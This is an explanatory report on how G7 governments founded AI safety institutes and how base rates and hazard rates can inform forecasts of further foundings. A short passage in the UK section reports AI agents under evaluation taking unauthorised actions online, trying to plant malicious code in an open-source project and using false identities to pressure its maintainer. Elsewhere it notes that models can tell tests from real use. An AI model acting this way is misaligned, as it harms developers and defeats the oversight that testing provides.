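# New AI safety organisations in the G7 countries: how fast they are founded and what base rates suggest

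## AI safety organisations, founding dates and base rates

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build the models. The United Kingdom opened the first one in November 2023. Most governments in the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) now have a similar body, sometimes with "security" or "standards" in its name instead of "safety". Governments have also formed or proposed several international bodies for the same work.

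Two questions remain open: how soon the G7 countries that still lack an institute will have one, and how likely it is that a new international AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members will be founded before 2029. The wording of the second question follows *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' probability estimates. A sensible starting point for both is how often, and how fast, governments founded comparable bodies in the past. The answers depend on the definitions of "founded", "new" and "comparable", each of which has several reasonable meanings.

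### Frontier models and why governments wanted to test them

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as producing text, images or computer code. "Frontier" AI means the most capable of these at a given moment. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed on a definition at a summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and also includes narrow systems that could do harm on the same scale.

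That definition moves as models improve, whereas legislators tend to want a fixed threshold. California's Senate Bill 53, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites as an example, sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. The definition in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has no threshold for computing power and includes agents and robots that run on frontier models. The moving definition works better for counting organisations, because a mandate to test "advanced" models keeps its meaning from one year to the next.

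*The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) reports that before the Bletchley summit, companies normally briefed officials on the risks of their own models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives three reasons not to rely on this. The companies that made the strongest models did most of the testing themselves, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge, for example about weapons, that a government will not give to a company. Finally, ministers meant to regulate AI at some point and needed staff who understood it. At the summit, the companies present agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and the countries committed to developing state-led testing "depending on their circumstances" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

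In a test of this kind, called an evaluation, testers give a model tasks to see which ones it can do. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists what the British institute looked at early on: whether a model could help with cyberattacks, whether it had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, whether it could carry out a series of actions by itself, and whether users could get round its safeguards. The tests have no pass mark, and the institute does not certify any model as safe or have a say over its release.

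The institute's modest role probably made it easy to copy. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed. A testing institute lets ministers do something in the meantime. It gathers evidence and can start work before parliament passes any law on AI.

It also has two weaknesses. The first is that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed before release, as Bengio and colleagues warn. The second is that the British institute cannot compel a company to hand over a model, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies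 had finished their own reviews. The interruption lasted 17 days, and the administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A country can therefore have an institute with no new models to test, so a founding date is only weak evidence of what an organisation can do.

The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, drew on his government's in-house expertise on 30 November 2026, when he read to a parliamentary committee from a letter the institute had sent him. Its staff believed, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).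 It's hard to say whether that offer will slow or speed up the founding of institutes in the G7 countries without one. They could borrow British testers and put off hiring their own, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several countries set up institutes with British help.

### Five kinds of organisation

Britain's AI Security Institute, as it is now called, is the standard example of a national testing institute. Araujo and colleagues describe the early institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as governmental, technical and focused on safety, with no regulatory powers. Such an institute need not be legally separate from the government. The British one, for example, describes itself as a directorate of a ministry.

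A regulator enforces law. The EU AI Office, for example, can use legal powers against companies that break the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It also represents the EU at meetings of safety institutes, and writers disagree about whether that makes it a safety institute itself. Mohanty and Bharadwaj say that it acts as the EU's institute. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that it is not an institute, because the European Commission designed it to enforce the Act and gave it the role later. The dispute doesn't affect the G7 count, because the EU is not one of the seven countries. It would matter if a G7 government gave model testing to a national regulator instead of founding an institute.

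The network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, links bodies that still answer to their own governments. Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to form it in Seoul in May 2024, and technical experts from the founding members were due to meet for the first time that November in San Francisco, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The network is an informal intergovernmental body, meaning a standing group that governments create by declaration or by agreement among ministers, without a treaty.

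A treaty organisation takes more work to create, because states must negotiate a text, sign it and then ratify it at home. It normally has a permanent secretariat. No treaty organisation for AI safety exists. The usual model for one is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) uses it as the model for a possible AI agency.

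Non-governmental groups do some of the same testing as government institutes. METR, an American nonprofit, was among the few organisations building safety evaluations in late 2022 and early 2023, before any government had an institute. A handful of people with a grant can start such a group in weeks, so how quickly these groups form doesn't indicate how quickly governments act.

### Dating a foundation

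Public bodies rarely begin on a single day. The founding stages are announcement by a minister, a formal decision by the cabinet or parliament, funding, and operation, when staff arrive and do the first piece of work.

| Stage | What happens in Arvenia | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement | The prime minister promises an AI safety institute at a summit | March 2024 |
| Formal decision | The cabinet adopts a decree creating it | November 2024 |
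| Funding | The institute's first budget takes effect | January 2025 |
| Operation | Staff test their first model | March 2026 |

Two researchers could correctly date the founding of Arvenia's institute to March 2024 and March 2026 if they count different events as the founding. The institute was founded before the end of 2024 if founding means the announcement or the formal decision, but not if it means funding or the start of operations. The order of these events can also vary, since some governments budget money before anyone has decided what the body will be.

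Announcement dates are the easiest to find because governments publicise them. But they come early in the founding process, so a list built on them will make governments look fast. It will also include bodies that never open.

Real comparisons also change with the choice of start date. The Centre for Future Generations compared how quickly the AI offices of the EU, the US and the UK had hired senior safety researchers, counting from the day each appointed its leadership, and the EU came last. When the think tank counted from funding and announcement instead, the EU fell another 40 days behind the US and another 80 behind the UK. The think tank also counted 81 days from the British institute's founding to its publication of a progress report. That figure is correct only if the count starts in June 2023, when an earlier taskforce got its leadership, some months before the name AI Safety Institute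 was in use.

### New, renamed and reassigned bodies

Whether that taskforce counts as new depends on the definition. A workable test is whether a government has created an organisation, with its own head and budget, for work that no earlier unit of that government did. Renaming an existing office or giving it an extra task does not meet this test.

The British case shows why counting foundings requires tracing an organisation's predecessors and changes of name. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of AI policies, lists a taskforce that operated from April 2023, the institute in November 2023, and a change of name in 2025. The UK government called the institute both "an evolution" of the taskforce and "a new institution" in the same document. The institute kept the taskforce's chair, research team and advisory board, but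 it became permanent, and parts of the taskforce's mission stayed with the ministry. The Centre for Future Generations nonetheless classifies it as built from scratch. All of these descriptions are defensible, but they describe one founding, usually dated to November 2023, and the 2025 renaming does not count as another.

Singapore instead designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre, as its AI safety institute, so it gained an institute without founding an organisation. Governments have a decent reason to do this, since Araujo and colleagues report the criticism that new institutes duplicate existing standards bodies. A designation like Singapore's should count for the question of when the remaining G7 countries will have an institute, provided the centre actually tests advanced models. If the members of an existing international body gave it a programme on AI safety,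 that should not count as a new international organisation, because the number of organisations would not change.

### Base rates and waiting times

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases, and it serves as a starting estimate for a new case. The set of past cases is called the reference class.

Suppose that at the start of 2010 six towns in a county have no public pool. Over the next ten years four of them open one, after two, four, six and eight years, and the other two don't. The base rate for opening a pool within a decade is then four in six, or two thirds. The county also has four villages, none of which built a pool. If the reference class includes them, the base rate falls to four in ten. Anyone who wants to predict what a neighbouring town will do has to judge, rather than calculate, whether it is more like the towns or the villages.

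The founding rate, which statisticians call a hazard rate, takes account of timing within the decade, which the base rate does not. It is the number of foundings divided by the total time that places spent without the thing while they could have founded it. Four of the towns built pools after two, four, six and eight years, and the other two went without for ten years each, for a total of 40 years without a pool. Four openings in 40 years is a rate of 0.1 per year, so a town without a pool had roughly a one in ten chance of getting one in any given year.

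The two towns without pools are censored cases, meaning we know only that their wait is longer than ten years. Leaving them out because they have no opening date would reduce the total waiting time to 20 years and double the rate to one in five. Estimating a founding rate from a list of existing AI safety institutes can lead to the same error, because the list omits countries that haven't founded one.

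The count should include only the years in which a founding was possible. If one of the towns without a pool had no council until 2015, nobody there could have ordered a pool before then, so it should contribute five years of waiting instead of ten. For AI, we similarly have to decide which year to start counting from. Governments could in principle have set up a testing body before 2023, but the example they later copied did not yet exist.

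A single rate also assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year and from place to place, which may not be true. Towns copy their neighbours, so each new pool can make the next one more likely, an effect political scientists call diffusion. On the other hand, the towns still without a pool after ten years may be the ones that never much wanted one, in which case a rate calculated from all six overestimates their chance of building one. The rate may likewise be too high for the G7 countries that have yet to found an institute. They have watched the others do it, and may just be slow or may have decided they can manage without one.

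## Official records: how the G7 countries founded their institutes

Six of the seven G7 governments have an AI safety institute. Italy does not, although two of its agencies have similar duties.

| Country | Announcement | Formal decision | Start of work | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | April 2023 (taskforce), 26 October 2023 (institute) | No separate date | 2 November 2023, with the taskforce's staff | Directorate of a ministry |
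| United States | 1 November 2023 | Executive order of 30 October 2023 set the tasks | Director named in February 2024, staff in place by autumn 2024 | Part of a standards agency |
| Japan | December 2023 | No separate date | 14 February 2024 | Part of an agency under the economy ministry |
| Canada | April 2024 | Federal budget of April 2024 | 12 November 2024 | Office inside the innovation ministry |
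| France | 31 January 2025 | No separate date | No separate date | Four existing bodies working together |
| Germany | 8 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | Early August 2026, formal announcement on 31 August | "Virtual" institute using two existing agencies |
| Italy | None | None | None | Two existing agencies have AI duties |

These intervals are short for new public bodies. Japan took about two months from promise to launch, Canada took seven months, and Germany took twelve weeks from the decision to the formal announcement. One reason is that none of the six governments created a new legal entity. Each put its institute inside a ministry or agency, or linked teams from several, which ministers can usually do without a new law. This makes new organisations harder to count, because it's debatable whether France and Germany have created one at all.

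Most of the dates also fall close to an international meeting. Britain and the United States made their announcements around the Bletchley summit. Canada launched its institute about a week before the network of institutes first met in San Francisco, and France did so ten days before it hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris. Germany decided a week before the G7 leaders met at Évian on 15 June 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes that meeting. I would not read too much into the German timing, because a security scare explains it better. But ministers do save announcements for summits, so a summit may well determine the month in which a government acts, even if it has little effect on whether the government acts.

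### The United Kingdom

The British government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, the institute's predecessor, in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak promised the institute on 26 October and launched it a week later, on 2 November, the second day of the summit. By then the taskforce had spent months hiring researchers. Counted from April, the founding took a little over six months, close to Canada's pace.

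The UK institute's budget is now £66 million a year, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The institute also has priority access to computing power and can pay more than the rest of the civil service. In his October 2026 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had "over a hundred" technical staff.

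The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The OECD wrongly dates the change to January 2025. It also describes the change as broadening the mandate to include cyberattacks and other hostile uses of AI. That seems overstated, because the institute was already testing whether models could help with cyberattacks. Kyle added work on criminal misuse but also ruled out a focus on bias and freedom of speech, so in one respect the mandate became narrower.

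In 2026 the institute moved closer to the Prime Minister. It had started out in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but by the autumn the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, was publishing the main news about it. In September Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time jobs to become the institute's vice-chair. She also became security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, a different body from the 2023 taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Narayan, whose speech the Cabinet Office and the business department published jointly, has a seat at the cabinet table.

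None of this proves that the institute has changed department. The Cabinet Office published *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) jointly with the institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital department, and the document does not name the institute's parent ministry. According to the document, the institute's scientists were testing the latest generation of models by 12 October, after the government had worked with developers and Washington. The institute and the cyber centre were also planning for incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) cause serious harm. Ministers were considering new legal duties to report such incidents but had not proposed giving the institute enforcement powers.

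An embarrassing incident also provides some evidence that the institute's testing is real. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, reports that in July 2026 AI agents under evaluation at the institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented false identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute found and disclosed the incident itself, and acknowledged that it had given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored its actions.

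### The United States

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) announced the American institute on 1 November 2023, a day before the British institute formally opened. It timed the announcement to coincide with Secretary Gina Raimondo's visit to the Bletchley summit, and named the British institute as a future partner. Britain had announced its own institute only days earlier, though its taskforce was older. The American institute was hosted by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards.

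The United States timed the announcement of its institute to the summit, but took the institute's tasks from President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two days earlier. NIST (2023) described the institute as part of its response to that order when it called for members of an accompanying research consortium on 2 November.

The US institute's founding is usually dated to November 2023. That is a reasonable choice, but it is the date of an announcement, and it is hard to say when the institute began to exist. A law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), reports the administration's announcement that NIST "will establish" it. Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director in February 2024, and NIST's newsletter on the appointment, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*,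 still used the future tense in one sentence ("will be established") and the past tense in the next. About a year after the executive order, the U.S. Department of Commerce reported that it had "established, staffed and stood up" the institute and that the consortium had about 280 members. The institute also signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The institute stayed open, and in June 2025 Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or US CAISI (Canada's institute has the same initials). Its revised mission put more weight on national security, innovation and American competitiveness. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (ARI), while Wählisch treats the new emphasis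 as a warning about how easily a new government can redirect an institute.

Both have a point. NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for US CAISI in March 2026:

- supporting the adoption of AI in the American economy
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

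The word "safety" does not appear among them. But Tanner and colleagues report that US CAISI announced agreements in May 2026 to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It therefore still counts as an AI safety institute, and the renaming does not count as a second founding.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model before release. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge, and gave NIST only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new arrangement would feed into US CAISI's evaluations or run in parallel with them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* mentions reports that US CAISI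 will have a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards the White House is pursuing.

Later that month Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had directed US CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he notes that the June order also calls for a classified process to measure models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the reports are right, US CAISI could keep testing as before without outsiders being able to check that it does. Anyone later deciding whether the United States "has" an institute would then be relying on signed agreements and budget lines.

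*NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by the company Granted AI, puts US CAISI's budget at $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in the previous two years, and reports that Congress rejected cuts the administration had proposed. Britain spends at least six times as much. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that everything the government has asked US CAISI to do would cost up to $84 million (IFP). Of that, $52 million would go to expert recruitment, evaluations and standards, monitoring and outreach, and most of the rest to computing power, contractors and other staff.

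US CAISI also has no statute of its own. A House Science Committee (2026) draft bill dated 16 June would give its director statutory duties, including making voluntary agreements with companies to evaluate their frontier systems. Transformer argues for a similar step, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on the grounds that a hostile administration could otherwise abolish the centre. When a minister founds an institute quickly by announcement, a later minister could close it just as quickly, although so far two administrations with very different views on AI have kept the US centre.

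### Japan, Canada and France

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the Japanese institute in December 2023, after a year in which Japan chaired the G7 and led its talks on AI. The government launched it on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry, with several other ministries taking part. Akiko Murakami became its first director. Within its first year, the institute published two guides for companies and others who do their own testing, one on what a safety evaluation should cover and one on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The British institute, by contrast, started by running its own tests.

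The founding date of Canada's institute depends on which event counts as the announcement. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau promised the institute in April 2024 as part of a C$2.4 billion package for AI, and that month's federal budget set aside C$50 million for it over five years. The government launched it in November 2024. The OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026) dates the announcement to November, which would imply that Canada went from announcement to operation at once, when the process took seven months.

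The Canadian institute has C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, which makes it closer in scale to US CAISI than to the British institute. It sits within Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal ministry for industry and research. The OECD lists its main activities as technical evaluation of advanced models, development of testing methods, and work with the other institutes. It also links the ministry with Canada's main AI research centres, Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. The OECD attributes the institute's founding to commitments Canada made at Bletchley, which would mean it opened a year after those commitments.

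France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. As Wählisch notes, the institute brings together four existing organisations. They are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a unit of data scientists that helps the state regulate online platforms. The government did not set up a separate legal entity. Two government departments, the secretariat for defence and national security and the directorate for enterprises, steer the organisations' joint work.

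Whether INESIA counts as a new organisation is a judgement call. It looks more like an agreement among existing organisations, since the laboratory and Inria were evaluating AI systems before 2025. France does have an AI safety institute in the narrower sense that the state has named a body to evaluate advanced models. INESIA's structure also makes its resources hard to compare with the British budget, because an ANSSI engineer who spends half the week on INESIA's work, for example, would be on the French payroll anyway.

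### Germany

Germany came sixth, and its institute is the least settled. The government endorsed the Seoul statement of intent in May 2024 but took more than two years to act. A group of researchers published a design for a German institute in October 2025, but according to Wählisch, the subject gained wider attention because of a public debate about whether criminals could use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, to attack the country's financial system.

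On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to found the institute. Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs the council, which also includes ministers and representatives of the security agencies. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* ("Government founds safety institute for artificial intelligence", 2026), published the next morning, reports that the council wanted one place to pool analysis of what modern AI models can do, including their risks, and to exchange findings with institutes abroad.

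At that point, the government had a plan for a virtual institute, which would have no legal form of its own and would use the capacity of existing agencies. The government calls this core the nucleus. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers security, such as how useful a model is for cyberattacks. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, among other things, covers safety more broadly. A spokesperson for the digital ministry reportedly confirmed in early August that the nucleus was at work and in contact with the British and French institutes and the EU AI Office.

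The formal announcement followed on 31 August, with Berlin as the location. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported that the institute had started work without a photo call or fanfare. The digital and interior ministries set it up together and describe it as a "think and do tank" with no regulatory role (Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026)). It began with models' cyber capabilities and is increasingly focusing on loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop a powerful system.

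So Germany has three possible founding dates: 8 June, early August and 31 August. The first is best for comparing Germany with other countries, because the government formally committed itself then. The differences are too small to affect a founding rate measured in years, but they could affect the answer to a forecasting question with a July deadline.

The institute's scope is not yet settled. Pralle and colleagues read the council's decision as mainly about cybersecurity. The nucleus has a wider brief, and the digital ministry has promised a second phase with more subjects and capacity. According to the August announcement, the institute will also assess the opportunities AI offers and pass security findings on to business and civil society. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to concentrate on threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty.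 Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and policing as well.

The argument over scope is partly about access. A company that lends the institute an unreleased model wants to be sure that the results won't be used in an enforcement case. That is a real worry in Germany because the Bundesnetzagentur, one of the two agencies that supply the institute's nucleus, took on central coordination of the AI Act's enforcement there at the end of July 2026. It also became the market surveillance authority for product sectors that no other body had supervised (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Pralle and colleagues point out that the agency could use what a developer had shared voluntarily as grounds for asking the European Commission to act against that developer. They suggest that the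 institute should give the two agencies only general findings that can't be traced to a company.

Wählisch worries, by contrast, that the institute's research will lead to nothing if it finds a serious threat and no authority has a duty to respond. He wants a formal process for acting on its evaluations. The two proposals conflict, but the institute could compromise by keeping ordinary results confidential and passing on a company's name only when a finding crosses a threshold known in advance. The government has so far said only that the institute will not regulate.

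Pralle and colleagues favour a limited company (GmbH) wholly owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation. They give two reasons. First, German law normally forbids bodies that depend on federal funding from paying staff more than comparable federal employees, which makes it harder to compete with AI companies for staff. SPRIND can make exceptions for compelling reasons. Second, SPRIND can carry over 30 per cent of its annual federal allocation to the next year, whereas an ordinary authority has to work with yearly budgets. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026) also calls for an exemption from the pay rule, and for a legal basis for access to classified material.

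Parliament had to pass a law to give SPRIND these freedoms, because company status alone does not provide them. It did so in 2023, four years after the government founded SPRIND. Pralle and colleagues accept that their proposal depends on similar legislation, and leave open whether a public authority could get comparable terms. If the German institute takes this route, its permanent form could easily be years away.

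The German institute also has no long-term budget. Proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, roughly the British institute's budget. The government told parliament in July that it could not yet give details of the permanent legal structure. By late October it still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding, and intended to build it up step by step, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). Regional politics may cause further delay. Munich, Saarbrücken, Darmstadt, Dresden and Bonn all had supporters as the institute's location, and the state of Saarland offered to cover the rent for a time. Its economy minister has said that Saarland will try again in the second phase.

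I would count Germany as having an institute from June 2026, with more hesitation than for the other five. The government made a formal decision, named the body, gave it a task and set people to work on leading models. But those people currently come from two older agencies, and a change of priorities at either could leave the institute without staff, even if nobody closed it.

### Italy

Italy assigned AI duties by law to existing agencies. Law 132 came into force on 10 October 2025 and made Italy the first EU member state with a comprehensive national law on AI. *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes how the duties are divided. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) promotes AI development and accredits the organisations that check whether products conform to the rules. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) supervises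 AI systems, with powers to inspect and impose penalties, and is the contact point for the EU. The central bank and the regulators of financial markets and insurance remain responsible for their own sectors.

Critics objected that the law gave these roles to agencies that answer to the government. In its opinion on the draft, the European Commission had already stressed that supervisors under the AI Act need full independence. That objection concerns regulators and would be weaker against a testing institute, since most of the institutes in the other G7 countries are part of ministries or their agencies.

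This law alone does not make either agency an AI safety institute. Checking whether a product follows the rules is different from finding out what a frontier model can do, and the law, as Cleary Gottlieb describes it, does not assign the second task to anyone. There is also no sign that Italy has founded a dedicated institute since then. In September 2026, Wählisch listed ten countries and the EU as having comparable institutes, and the list did not include Italy.

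Still, Italy may be closer to having an institute than its empty row in the table suggests. Germany built the nucleus of its institute from a cybersecurity agency and a market surveillance authority, and Italy's ACN is both. The government could probably order the ACN by decree to evaluate frontier models and give the team a name, which would leave Italy with roughly what Germany had in August 2026. But it seems to lack a reason to do so. Unlike Britain and France, Italy has not hosted an AI summit, and its government might reasonably expect the EU AI Office to do the testing.

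### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office by a decision of January 2024 and placed it inside its department for digital policy. As Wählisch notes, the Office evaluates general-purpose models and enforces the AI Act, and none of the six national institutes does both. The authority that tests a developer's model therefore also supervises the developer's legal obligations.

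The Office matters to the G7 count mainly as a possible substitute for national institutes. France, Germany and Italy are EU members, and each could argue that Brussels already does the work. Pralle and colleagues give the best reply, which is that national security remains the responsibility of each member state. They add that the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market as a whole, so the Office might pay little attention to a threat that mainly concerned one country's power grid or intelligence service. France and Germany evidently accepted some version of that argument, since both founded institutes after the Office existed. Italy has not founded one so far.

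### Two borderline cases

In October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which is clearly new but will do different work from the AI safety institutes. It will be an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing power, model credits and access to its models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments.

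The Lab would more easily count as a new organisation than INESIA or the German nucleus, but it does not fit the definition of an AI safety institute. Its mission is to use frontier AI against biological threats, some of which AI may make worse, and the announcement does not mention testing models for dangerous abilities. It is also unusual for a public body because it is independent of government and relies on help from two AI companies. Leaving it out does not change the national count, since Britain has had an institute since 2023. A forecaster who asked how often G7 governments create *any* organisation concerned with AI risks would have to include the Lab, and would get a higher rate.

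New York State's AI centre, which dates from November 2026, does not add to the count of countries, because a state is not a G7 member and the United States already has a national institute. A founding rate that included the centre would also have to include the time during which the other 49 states, the Canadian provinces and the German *Länder* could have founded one.

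## Comparative surveys: kinds of institute, spread outside the G7 and non-governmental groups

Surveys of AI safety institutes differ on which jurisdictions have one. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues counted seven: the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. In August 2025 *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, by Segun, Adams and colleagues, also listed seven, with South Korea in place of France, although France had announced INESIA more than six months earlier. The second list is a passing remark in a paper about Africa, so the omission of France may be a slip. INESIA is easy to overlook because it is an arrangement among four older bodies and looks little like the British institute.

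### The first-wave study

Araujo and colleagues used a loose test to decide which bodies to discuss and a stricter one for which belonged to the "first wave". They gave three reasons for including bodies with other names: analysts already grouped them with the institutes, some governments described their own bodies that way, and the bodies filled the role at international meetings.

A first-wave body was supposed to be governmental, technical and focused on safety, with no regulatory powers, no general responsibility for AI policy and no complex bureaucracy. Only the British, American and Japanese institutes qualified. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, summarises the study as covering jurisdictions that use the term "AI Safety Institute". That test would be simpler, but it would also include Canada, which used the name and was not in the first wave.

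| Jurisdiction | Main activities, October 2024 | Classification by Araujo and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | Evaluations, research, international coordination | First wave |
| United States | Evaluations, developing and setting standards | First wave |
| Japan | Evaluations, developing standards | First wave |
| EU | Codes of practice, regulation, evaluations | Same period, but distinct |
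| Singapore | Research | Possibly similar to the first wave |
| Canada | Evaluations | Possibly similar to the first wave |
| France | Research and innovation, evaluations | Possibly a new trend |

Two of the seven had barely begun. Canada's institute was a month from launching. The French entry was an AI Evaluation Center run by Inria and LNE, two later members of INESIA, which did not exist yet. The Centre for Future Generations says the Evaluation Center started in July 2024, about seven months before INESIA was announced in January 2025. For the G7 count, the later date seems the better choice for France's founding because the government presented INESIA as its national institute, but the earlier one is defensible.

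According to the study, evaluations are the core activity of the first wave and feed into three functions: research, standards and cooperation. In research, the British institute had released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use and was exploring safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The American institute had drafted guidance for developers on preventing misuse of their models. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use other institutes' work.

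Work on standards turns test methods into procedures that others can follow. The Japanese institute mapped its country's AI guidelines for business onto NIST's risk management framework. The British institute left setting standards to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. The EU AI Office went furthest, because a company that follows its codes of practice can more easily show that it complies with the AI Act.

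Cooperation includes summits, joint scientific reviews and agreements between institutes. For example, the British institute evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, and the American institute received the results.

These functions were partly plans. Araujo and colleagues note that only the British institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations by then, while the American one had detailed intentions and some signs of activity. So in October 2024, a year after governments began founding these institutes, only one was well documented as a public body that tests advanced models. A country's presence on the list showed that its government had chosen this kind of institution, but it was much weaker evidence that the institute was testing models.

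The study also discusses criticisms of the institutes. One is that they focus too narrowly on model safety. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that developers can game red teaming and standard tests, and that testing a model by itself reveals little about its effects across the settings where people use it. Critics in the United States objected that a focus on safety would hold back American companies in competition with China. Araujo and colleagues suggest that institutes could answer both groups by publishing the order in which they plan to address problems.

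Another criticism is that the institutes depend on companies. They need good relations with developers to get early access to models, which could make them lenient or weaken political support for binding rules. Access was also uncertain. News outlets reported in 2024 that companies had not given the British institute the access they had promised, but the institute denied this.

Duplication is the criticism most relevant to founding rates. The institutes overlap with standards bodies and with one another, since each mainly runs general tests that are not specific to its country. Araujo and colleagues expect diminishing returns as more countries join in. They propose that newcomers specialise or that smaller countries share a regional institute. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, could work on the governance of computing power because both matter to the semiconductor supply chain. They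 also note that some redundancy is useful, because a second tester may catch what the first one missed. Still, if later institutes add less than earlier ones did, a government without one has less reason to found it, and Italy can make that argument more easily in 2026 than Germany could in 2024.

Araujo and colleagues made one forecast, that France might start a second wave of institutes with more emphasis on innovation, which could appeal to developing countries. The result has been mixed. The emphasis did shift towards innovation, but most visibly within the first wave, when the US government gave US CAISI a mission that includes innovation and competitiveness. The name of France's institute, INESIA, refers to evaluation and security.

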